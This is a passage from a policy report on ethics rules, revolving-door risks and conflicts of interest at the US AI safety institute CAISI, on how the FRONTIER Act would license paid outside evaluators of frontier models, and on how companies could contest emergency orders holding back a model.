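He has a point about the sales, since xAI and Meta are among the companies an institute would have to judge. But "approved" is too strong, at least for the crypto waiver. According to the passages Warren quotes, the White House had to consult the ethics office, but the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", which here meant the White House. Trump had also fired the office's Senate-confirmed director, and Warren could not tell whether the consultation came before or after the firing. Sacks's disclosure form was not public, so the public could not check the 3.8%.

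The ethics office needs a head both parties trust. In June 2026 Trump picked Michael Chamberlain, who had frequently raised ethics concerns about President Biden's appointees, to lead it (Bogardus, *Trump picks conservative watchdog to head ethics office*, 2026).

There was also a dispute about how many days Sacks had worked. In a U.S. Senate (2025) letter that September, Warren and seven other members of Congress calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on July 25 if he had worked every business day. Craft had earlier told the press that he was dividing his weeks to stay under the limit. Under the ethics office's guidance, any day with more than trivial work counts. The government had not published a count of his days, so the public could not tell who was right.

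Sacks left the post in 2026 and joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The council is an advisory committee, so its members can qualify for the easier kind of waiver. Trump has since asked the council for a report on AI risks, ABC News says.

None of this proves that Sacks gave bad advice, but outsiders have to take the White House's word that he didn't. A statute could require the institute to publish every waiver on the day it takes effect, along with the dollar value of the interest. It could also forbid waivers for people who test models or decide on orders.

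### Disputes over who should run CAISI

Collin Burns's brief appointment in April 2026 is a harder case, because people disagree about whether it involved a conflict. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. His LinkedIn profile showed him on Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024.

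Recent work for a developer is a real conflict of interest, but it has standard remedies. Burns could have sold any shares he held, and ethics regulations would normally have barred him from matters involving Anthropic for a year. That would have been inconvenient in an office that tests five companies, but a deputy could have handled Anthropic's models. If the Post is right that the White House objected more to his former employer than to the conflict, no ethics rule would have saved the appointment. Removing someone for having worked at an unpopular company is political interference.

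Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, came from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and had no such obvious tie. After he resigned in July, the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It still had not done so in November. An acting director who also runs all of NIST has little time for the office and is not in a strong position to defend its findings.

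Officials outside CAISI can matter just as much. As a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, helped broker the early-access agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reported in June that he was leaving and planned to start an outside institution to influence AI policy. The agreements were useful, and there is no sign that he used them to favor anyone. But rules that cover only the institute's employees would not have applied to him.

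Conservatives make a similar complaint about the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

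Anthropic was barely a year old at the time, and many people who favor AI safety rules have no link to it. Even if the complaint is fair, section 208 would probably not have applied, because a funder's investments are not the personal investments of people at the nonprofit it supports. Both parties so have some reason to want officials to disclose who funded their previous employers.

### Industry members on an oversight board

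Senator Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would bring company experts inside on purpose, alongside independent ones. Under the U.S. Senate text, the board would have to adopt a written conflict-of-interest policy that does the following:

- Members owe a fiduciary duty to the board, so they must put it ahead of their employers while doing its work.
- They publicly disclose all relevant financial and employment relationships.
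- They report conflicts, including apparent ones.
- They stay out of deliberations and votes from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit".

A member who broke the policy would lose their seat. The bill had no cosponsors in August, according to PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), but any board with industry members would need similar rules.

The disclosure rule is good, and stricter than the one Sacks faced. The recusal rule is weaker than it looks. Suppose the board is deciding how well a model must do on a biology test before it counts as dangerous, and a Google employee votes for a threshold just above the score of Google's model. Google would benefit, but the employee could call the benefit indirect because the threshold applied to everyone. The board could adopt a tighter definition, but its members would be writing a rule that applies to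 them.

The bill also does not limit how many board members come from industry or what jobs members take afterwards. It does not define "affiliated", so a person who left a developer last month and still holds its shares might count as independent. The board could discuss companies' proprietary information in closed session, and the bill does not expressly require a competitor's employee to leave. Read literally, the list of qualifications requires each outside expert to be both affiliated and unaffiliated with a developer, because the drafters joined the items with "and".

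It is not clear whether section 208 would apply to these members either. It covers committee members who serve as special government employees, but generally not those who represent an industry. The duty to put the board first suggests that Warner means the members to be special government employees. In that case, company employees would probably need waivers to help set thresholds for their employers' models.

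Congress was much stricter in 2002, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The board has five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be current or former certified public accountants. If one of those two chairs the board, they must not have practiced for at least five years before their appointment. No member may share in an accounting firm's profits or take payments from one, apart from fixed payments such as a pension. Former members may not practice before the board for a year after they leave.

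These limits worked better for the board's members than for its staff. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired a board employee who brought a confidential list of audits that the board planned to inspect. Another employee, hoping for a job at KPMG, later leaked more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the firm $50 million in 2019, partly over the leaks. An AI institute would have the same weakness, because a tester who moves to a developer knows the questions on the next test.

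An AI board could copy the 2002 approach by capping the number of members with industry experience and excluding current employees. The companies' experts could still explain how their models work, but only as witnesses without a vote. The drawback is that knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within months, so someone who left the industry five years ago may not know much about current ones.

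### Does the revolving door make regulators lenient?

The evidence on whether officials favor potential future employers is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) used detailed data from the US Patent and Trademark Office and found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The patents they granted in these cases were broader and of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. An appendix reports that examiners removed 1.42 fewer claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers, for firms they later joined.

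The effect was largest in years when firms were hiring many examiners and smaller in recessions. This pattern is hard to explain by friendship or a shared outlook, which should not depend on the job market. It is also worrying for the institute, because AI companies are competing hard for the kind of people it needs.

In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal found that SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms were, if anything, tougher in their cases, presumably because winning hard cases showed employers their skill. The exception was the Washington office, where there were some signs of leniency. The study followed the careers of 336 lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It judged how tough each case was by measures such as how much of the losses the agency recovered and whether it named the chief executive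 as a defendant.

Counts of people changing jobs are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they don't show whether anyone decided a case differently. Chicago Booth's *Should we stop revolving door* reports that former SEC staff filed 789 notices in five years of their intent to represent outside companies before the agency, some within days of leaving. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found in 2016 that 15 of 55 reviewers of cancer drugs at the Food and Drug Administration later worked or consulted for drug companies. A review of the research in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concluded that the revolving door can be good or bad depending on the agency.

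Patent examiners make many technical decisions that hardly anyone notices, so rejecting a patent does little for their reputation, whereas SEC trial lawyers can build a reputation by winning a few public cases. CAISI's testers are currently closer to the examiners, because there is almost no public record of their recent work on American models. If the institute published its results with the testers' names on them, finding a serious flaw would help a tester's career. Publication would therefore be a simple protection against leniency, as well as useful to the public.

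The case against a strict ban on hiring from the industry is that few other people can do the work. The British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI, and this has not obviously hurt its tests. A rule excluding anyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the previous two years would have kept out Burns and many others. It makes more sense to set strict limits on what people own and which decisions they take part in, and fairly loose ones on where they used to work.

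### Pressure from above

Ethics rules about money would not protect the institute from White House pressure. In October, the month the administration planned to put three CAISI officials under White House supervision, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as AI czar. According to Reuters, Clayton is to coordinate efforts to maintain American leadership in AI. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISI's informal reporting to the White House asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

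Voters elect a president to set priorities, and ordering a major product off the market is a political decision as well as a technical one, so the president has a legitimate role in it. A workable firewall would let the White House decide how to respond to the institute's findings without letting it dictate them.

Separating promotion from regulation, as Congress did when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, helps with only part of this problem. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took much of its staff from the old agency, so its habits did not change immediately. Presidents also kept some power over the commission, and Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

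A written integrity policy offers little protection if violating it has no consequences, as the Commerce Department's own history shows. In 2019 one of its agencies, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, issued an unsigned statement that backed Trump's mistaken claim that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama and criticized the agency's own forecasters. An outside panel found that the acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. The finding did little lasting harm to his career, and Trump nominated him to lead the agency in 2025.

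Tax law has a stronger rule. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Congress could apply the same rule to tests of a particular model. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, a president would probably argue that Congress cannot forbid him to instruct his own subordinates. A duty to record and publish such contacts would be easier to defend, because the president could still give the instruction.

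### A set of clauses and what they would cost

| Clause | What it would require | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Divestment | People who test models or decide on orders sell all stakes in AI developers within 90 days, with no waivers | Some candidates will refuse, and private shares are hard to sell |
| Recusal | Staff stay away from a former employer's models for two years, and the institute publishes the list | Fewer people for each test, and leaders must sometimes hand over to a deputy |
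| Cooling-off | Testers wait six months, on full pay, before joining a developer whose model they tested in their last year; leaders wait a year | About $1 million a year for testers, and some lost recruits |
| Published contacts | Staff log any attempt by a company, the White House or another agency to influence a finding, and the institute publishes the log | Paperwork, less candor, and delays where the subject is classified |
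| Protected dissent | A tester can attach a signed disagreement, which the Secretary must read before acting and the institute must publish unless it is classified | Slower decisions, and useful material for a company that sues |

Divestment would be hardest on individuals. An engineer with $4 million in shares that cost her almost nothing would normally owe about $950,000 in federal tax, at the top rate, if she sold them. An existing tax rule lets officials who must sell for ethics reasons defer that tax if they move the money into diversified funds or government bonds. The rule excludes special government employees, which is a good reason to hire testers full time. A private developer may also have to approve any sale, so Congress should require covered developers to allow it or buy the shares back. Until she sells, the engineer would have to stay out of any test that could affect the shares'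 value.

The $1 million estimate for cooling-off pay assumes that a quarter of 40 technical staff leave each year, all for developers whose models they have tested. At IFP's assumed salary of $195,200, six months' pay for ten people comes to $976,000, or about 5% of the House bill's budget. The testers would bear a larger cost. If a company offered $800,000 a year, waiting six months would cost a tester about $300,000 even after the government's payments. Some people would never apply on those terms, so six months seems more realistic than a stricter two-year wait.

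Publishing contacts between companies and the institute would have much smaller drawbacks. For many pending decisions, the Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby it privately to file a summary, usually within two business days, and companies have adapted. The institute would have to exempt routine technical conversations, or company engineers would stop answering its questions during a test.

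Protected dissent goes further than existing whistleblower law, which mainly protects employees who report lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or a specific danger to the public. A tester who thinks her boss has misread a result may not be covered. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for such disagreements, and the institute could adopt something similar. A company contesting an order would quote any dissent in its favor, but that is acceptable because a court should know if the government's own experts disagreed.

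## Who checks the outside evaluators that companies pay?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would check outside evaluators, mainly by licensing them and revoking the licenses of those that do poor work. The evaluators would have good access to developers' systems and would report directly to the government, but each developer would still choose and pay its own evaluator. The best evidence on that arrangement comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. It suggests that licensing does little to keep evaluators honest when the companies they check choose and pay them. Auditors became far more truthful when someone else chose them, paid them and rechecked their work.

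### Why most plans use private evaluators

The government does not have enough people. The 40 or so technical staff the House CAISI bill would fund might be enough to test major models before release, but not to watch what happens inside half a dozen companies all year. A private evaluator can pay its staff more than a federal agency can, and charge the developer for the work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds a legal reason for having private firms do the technical work under federal oversight. It predicts that federal agencies will become less neutral after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and less able to rely on their own expertise after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws.

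Companies could also assess themselves. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, considers this option in *Independent Evaluations*. The paper accepts that internal evaluations are currently more mature than outside ones, but concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, partly because people tend to be forgiving of their own work.

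The FRONTIER Act draws on a model that Fathom promotes and describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In this model, the government sets safety outcomes, and licensed organizations compete to verify that AI systems meet them. Developers can opt in to earn a trusted signal of safety and some legal clarity. The bill instead makes verification compulsory for the biggest developers.

Payment gives an evaluator a reason to please the company it is judging, even if nobody offers a bribe. If the evaluator reports a serious flaw, the developer can hire a more lenient one next year, and other developers may hear about the report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers also use outside assessors as extra capacity when their own teams are busy. That is a reasonable use of a contractor, but a firm that depends on such work is in a poor position to contradict its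 client.

Developers also control access to unreleased models. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten Redwood's existence, because it depends little on them. The same loss would be a greater threat to a firm whose whole business was testing frontier models.

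### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of paid evaluator. A compliance auditor would check once a year whether a developer follows its published risk framework. An independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. Every large frontier developer would need an auditor, and very large ones would also need an IVO.

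The bill is stricter about the auditors' conflicts of interest, even though judging a framework is much harder than checking compliance with one. Under section 4 of the House text, a developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

Section 5, which covers IVOs, contains neither ban. Section 3 instead requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs within 180 days. The rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to examine the independence of their own staff and leaders.

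The Under Secretary would have to write these rules before licensing anyone, so IVOs would never operate without them. But the rules could be weak from the start, or a later Under Secretary could weaken them. A developer's lawyers could also argue that Congress left the two bans out of section 5 on purpose, since it included them in section 4. Congress could resolve this by copying two sentences from section 4 into section 5.

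Even the rules for auditors have gaps. If a member of the audit team owns shares in the developer, the report must disclose the conflict, but the bill does not expressly keep that person off the team. It also does not expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design, which is one of Desai's concerns. An AI law could easily borrow from accounting law, which since 2002 has restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the listed companies they audit.

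### How an IVO would work

To get a license, an applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. It would also have to list its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The Under Secretary could set up expert panels to advise on licenses.

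The bill does not define that independence. Read literally, the condition would exclude any firm that depends on developers' fees, which are supposed to fund IVOs, so the regulations would have to set a weaker standard. One possible standard comes from international accounting ethics rules, which treat it as a warning sign when a single listed client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees two years in a row. If there were six very large developers paying equal fees, an IVO that served all six and did no other work would get about 17% from each, so it would exceed that threshold even with the entire market as clients.

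Large accounting and consulting firms would easily pass a test of whether they depend on AI developers for income, because they have thousands of other clients. But some of them also sell AI companies' products or advise those companies, and few have much experience testing frontier models. The Under Secretary would probably have to choose between specialists who depend on developers for income and big firms with many other business ties to them.

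The developer would then choose a licensed IVO. Very large developers would have a year to do so, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with room for a client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules, the deadline would fall at least 18 months after enactment. If nobody obtained a license, the duty to hire one would never begin.

The sections on IVOs set no minimum contract length. They do not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after an unfavorable report, or require the developer to explain why. Replacement would not erase the report, but every IVO would know that it could lose a client by writing an unfavorable one.

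The rules on access are much better. A developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose confidentiality and security measures only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would describe in its report any important limit on its work, and a developer that withheld access could owe up to $1 million a day. Evaluators now have to ask developers for access, so a legal guarantee would largely end their dependence on developers' goodwill.

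An IVO would report at least every six months, covering both internal use of models and public releases. It would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, that its recommended corrections were no longer adequate, or that the developer had told the government something misleading. Each report would start a series of deadlines.

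| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer tells the IVO what it will correct | By day 14 | By day 7 |
| IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | By day 21 | By day 14 |
| Developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary | By day 30 | By day 21 |
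| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | By day 30 | Not required |

Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is probably the best safeguard in the bill, because the developer could not withhold bad news or bargain over the final text before officials saw it. However, the bill does not forbid an IVO from showing its client a draft first. The IVO's opinion on the corrections would also reach the government through the developer, up to nine days after the IVO gave it. Sending that opinion to both at the same time would be safer.

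Oddly, developers would not have to publish supplemental reports, which are the most likely to contain alarming news. Some of that news might help an attacker, but the bill already lets developers redact published reports for security. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The same process would work for supplemental reports.

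If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The IVO would have no discretion over the referral once it had made the finding, but deciding that a risk is imminent takes a good deal of judgment, and the finding could cost the IVO's own client billions.

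### What a careless IVO would risk

An IVO would risk its license more than its money. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license on any of these findings:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- A model it verified falls short of acceptable safety.
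- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other duties under section 5.

An IVO that verified an unsafe model could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, perhaps too strong. An IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness in every report, which would make it hard for the developer and the government to tell which ones mattered.

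Revocation is also a hard threat to carry out in a small market. If there were three IVOs and the Under Secretary closed one, the other two might not have the staff to take over its clients. The big accounting firms went from five to four when Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and officials have worried ever since about losing another. The bill bans IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine for it. A schedule of fines would give the Under Secretary a penalty short of closing a firm, though general federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to an agency.

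Lawsuits would add almost no pressure. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by its "willful misconduct", which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's definition of this misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and drugs. An IVO that followed the bill's rules and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of it.

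Suppose an IVO carelessly misses a flaw, and the model then carries out a cyberattack that costs hospitals and banks $3 billion but injures nobody. The victims could recover nothing from the IVO, even if they could prove it had lied.

There is a decent argument for some immunity, because no small evaluator could survive a billion-dollar claim or buy insurance against one. Without protection, the only applicants might be very large or very reckless firms. But a limit on damages would solve that problem. Congress could cap an IVO's liability at, say, ten times its annual fee from the developer, and remove the cap for deliberate lies. Damages up to that cap would still hurt a careless firm, but evaluators could get insurance.

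The remaining check is a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, which would count the licensed IVOs, assess their capacity and the barriers to new entrants, look for threats to their independence, and recommend changes to the law. The first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before most developers had hired an IVO. These reports could show Congress that the market was failing, but they would not correct a bad assessment of a particular model.

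### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting plants choose their auditors

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when companies no longer choose the auditors they pay for. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012) reports the results. Since 1996, the state's high court had required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator.

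The system's rules included several of the FRONTIER Act's protections. The regulator certified each audit team and recertified it every two years, and an auditor could lose its certification if its reports proved false. The rules also barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, a limit the FRONTIER Act does not set for IVOs. But the regulator's review of auditors was mostly a formality, and plants, auditors and officials all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

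The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in and around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit (about $1,000 at the time) from a central pool, not from the plant.
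- Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

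Under the old system, auditors' reports were 29 percentage points more likely than back-checks to show a reading within the legal limit. The gap was wider for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Many auditors had probably not taken the measurements. Plants paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit cost about 40,000.

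The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from finding better auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. The average reduction was 0.165 standard deviations in the 2012 paper and 0.21 in J-PAL's later summary. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders. The share of plants within the pollution limits hardly changed.

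The researchers also had retired officials inspect some plants about four times a year instead of two. These plants received more citations but did not pollute significantly less, according to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report on the project. More inspections alone achieved little, perhaps because penalties were still several steps away.

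Gujarat adopted the main reforms statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, plants now pay a fixed price for audits, and software assigns the auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can decide who audits whom.

This is unusually good evidence, because researchers can rarely compare an auditor's report with the truth. But the treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central pay, a higher fee and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers found signs that the accuracy bonus helped separately, though they inferred this by comparing the two years, not from random selection.

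They also warned that their results might not apply to other industries, such as finance. But J-PAL, the research center they belong to, thinks an adapted version would produce similar results elsewhere.

Auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, and this pattern partly persisted under the new system. If IVOs behaved similarly, they would be least reliable in reporting the most important finding, that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

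Gujarat's cheap audits also drove out good auditors. Many of the most reputable had cut back or closed their audit businesses and moved into consulting. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the White House accord needs rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The author's firm would probably benefit from such rules, but the Gujarat evidence supports the argument.

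### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies are a closer match to frontier AI in one respect, because they judged complicated products for a small number of powerful clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other debts into securities and paid an agency to rate how likely the securities were to be repaid. A bank that disliked the rating it expected could go to another agency. By mid-2009, 80% of the collateralized debt obligations (a particularly complex kind of security) that Standard & Poor's had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Duflo and colleagues cite.

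Payment does not explain all of that, because the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. But John Griffin and Dragon Tang found evidence of commercial pressure within a single agency. Its surveillance team, which monitored ratings later, judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

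In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would be paid upfront, even if the bank selling a security rejected their rating. A ban on pay tied to results would do roughly the same for AI evaluators. Under the agreement, the bank still chose the agency. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to many of these securities, but the final law only required a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the idea.

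The comparison between rating agencies and IVOs is good on incentives but weaker on how mistakes come to light. A downgrade or a default eventually shows that a rating was wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and an IVO calls it safe, there will most likely be no disaster, and nobody will learn that the IVO was wrong. Market reputation is therefore likely to discipline IVOs even less than it disciplined the rating agencies. But IVOs would have to give the government their reasoning and list the flaws they found, which would make a lazy assessment easier to spot than a lazy letter grade.

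Boeing's 737 MAX is a less exact comparison, because an IVO would at least be a separate organization. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The case is a better warning about the accord's internal teams, and about a regulator that delegates so much technical work that it can no longer question the results.

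### A registry or a clearinghouse

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would come from a registry at the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay them as long as the payments did not depend on results, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the department of an imminent threat, The News International reported. The draft therefore puts a ban on results-based pay in the statute, while the FRONTIER Act leaves that ban to regulation. But a fixed fee does not help much if the client can hire someone else next year. Even with a flat fee, auditors under Gujarat's old system would still have had a reason to lie to keep their clients.

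The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign evaluators to developers, rather than letting developers choose them. The clearinghouse would also accredit evaluators against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry, and use the money to support an evaluation market that new firms could enter. This is the only one of these proposals to address the problem the Gujarat experiment identified.

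| System | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | A lottery | A central pool, at a set price | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | The developer | The developer | Under Secretary can order another assessment |
| Anthropic's draft | Apparently the developer | The developer, regardless of results | Not reported |
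| FAS clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse oversees evaluators |

The clearinghouse's main weakness is that its fees would be voluntary. A developer with something to hide would have little reason to join, and one that disliked its evaluator could threaten to leave. A compulsory fee for very large developers would avoid this, and those developers could afford it.

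A government body that assigns evaluators could also come under political pressure, as critics fear CAISI will. An official could send a friendly evaluator to a favored company or a hostile one to its rival. Gujarat's software deals with this by giving no one discretion over assignments. A public lottery among qualified IVOs would do the same, with exceptions only for documented conflicts.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that an independent nonprofit run a shared fund, with advice from industry and civil society. That would give the White House less influence over the money, but the nonprofit would need rules to keep contributors from controlling it.

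A buyer who would lose money if the report were wrong could also hire the evaluator. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, suggests that insurers could require audits before covering AI companies or businesses that depend on AI, and that large customers could demand audits too (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). This could start without a new law. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, so one that covers $500 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $1 trillion one. Insurance therefore can't replace public oversight of catastrophic risks, though it could support ordinary AI audits.

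### Adapting the Gujarat design to six developers

A pollution back-check is fairly simple, because two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. AI evaluators have no comparable measurement to repeat. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If two IVOs disagreed about a developer's risk framework, that would not necessarily mean either was dishonest.

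Still, another team could recheck much of an IVO's work. It could rerun the tests on the same version of the model, try to break the same safeguards, and confirm that the IVO interviewed the people and read the records it listed. Back-checks would catch laziness and dishonesty, which were most of the problem in Gujarat, more reliably than bad judgment.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the bill does not require any of these back-checks, require that they be selected at random, or forbid the original IVO from doing them. A regulation could add all three requirements.

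The institute would need to check a larger share of the work than Gujarat did, since there would be far fewer reports. Suppose three IVOs each write four reports a year. If the institute randomly rechecked 20% of them, an IVO would have a 41% chance of going a whole year without a check. If it rechecked 50%, the chance would fall to 6%. Suppose each check took 20 staff-months, about what an institute with 40 technical staff could spend on each major model. Rechecking half of the 12 reports each year would then take a quarter of its technical staff's time. That is a large commitment but probably worth it, because the checks would also keep the government's own experts skilled enough to question an IVO.

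Random assignment would need more changes. An auditor can learn enough about a textile plant in a day, but an IVO might need months to understand a developer's systems, so yearly reassignment would waste much of that work. It would also spread sensitive knowledge of model weights and security among more people. A three-year term would be more practical, and the developer could not end it early without the Under Secretary's consent. The developer could object to an IVO because it had worked for a close rival, but not because it had been harsh.

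A lottery among so few firms would also not guarantee quality. If only one of three IVOs understood biological risks well, most developers would draw one of the others. The bill lets IVOs subcontract to specialists, which would help. The lottery could also include only IVOs qualified for the developer's main risks.

None of this would make developers act on what the IVOs found. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they feared losing their electricity, but a developer whose precautions were merely inadequate would face no clear penalty under the FRONTIER Act. Making evaluators more honest would give the government better information, but Congress would also need to penalize developers who ignore the findings.

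## How could a company contest an order to hold back its model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could ask the Secretary of Commerce for a hearing as soon as it received an emergency order, but it might wait more than six weeks before a judge could examine the evidence. If the Secretary withdrew the order before then, a judge might never do so. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the government to persuade a judge before it could suspend a model. A compromise looks better than either, with the Secretary able to act at once but required to justify the order to a judge within days.

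### From warning to final order

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text provides for two orders. The first is provisional and needs little proof. A final order can follow, and it needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the Secretary's main reasons. The Secretary decides on both orders and must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

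The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a "preliminary determination" that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets no standard of evidence for this determination, and the Secretary can act before anyone has tested the model. The Secretary must normally warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem and make its case. The bill sets no minimum period for this, so one afternoon might be enough.

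The Secretary can skip the warning if the risk is too imminent to allow one. This could easily become normal practice, because every emergency order already requires a claim that a catastrophic risk is imminent, and much of the same evidence would justify skipping the warning. The Secretary would have to explain in writing why there was no warning, to the company when serving the order and to Congress within three days. The company would then get a prompt chance to fix the problem.

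The order would have to describe with "reasonable particularity" what creates the risk, set out the restrictions, and state the conditions for lifting them. If a fix could remove the danger, the order would also have to describe the fix.

The bill requires a written order but not a written warning, and Congress should require both. A written warning would have helped in June, when Anthropic said the government had given it no specifics. According to Lawfare, David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Written records would show which account is right.

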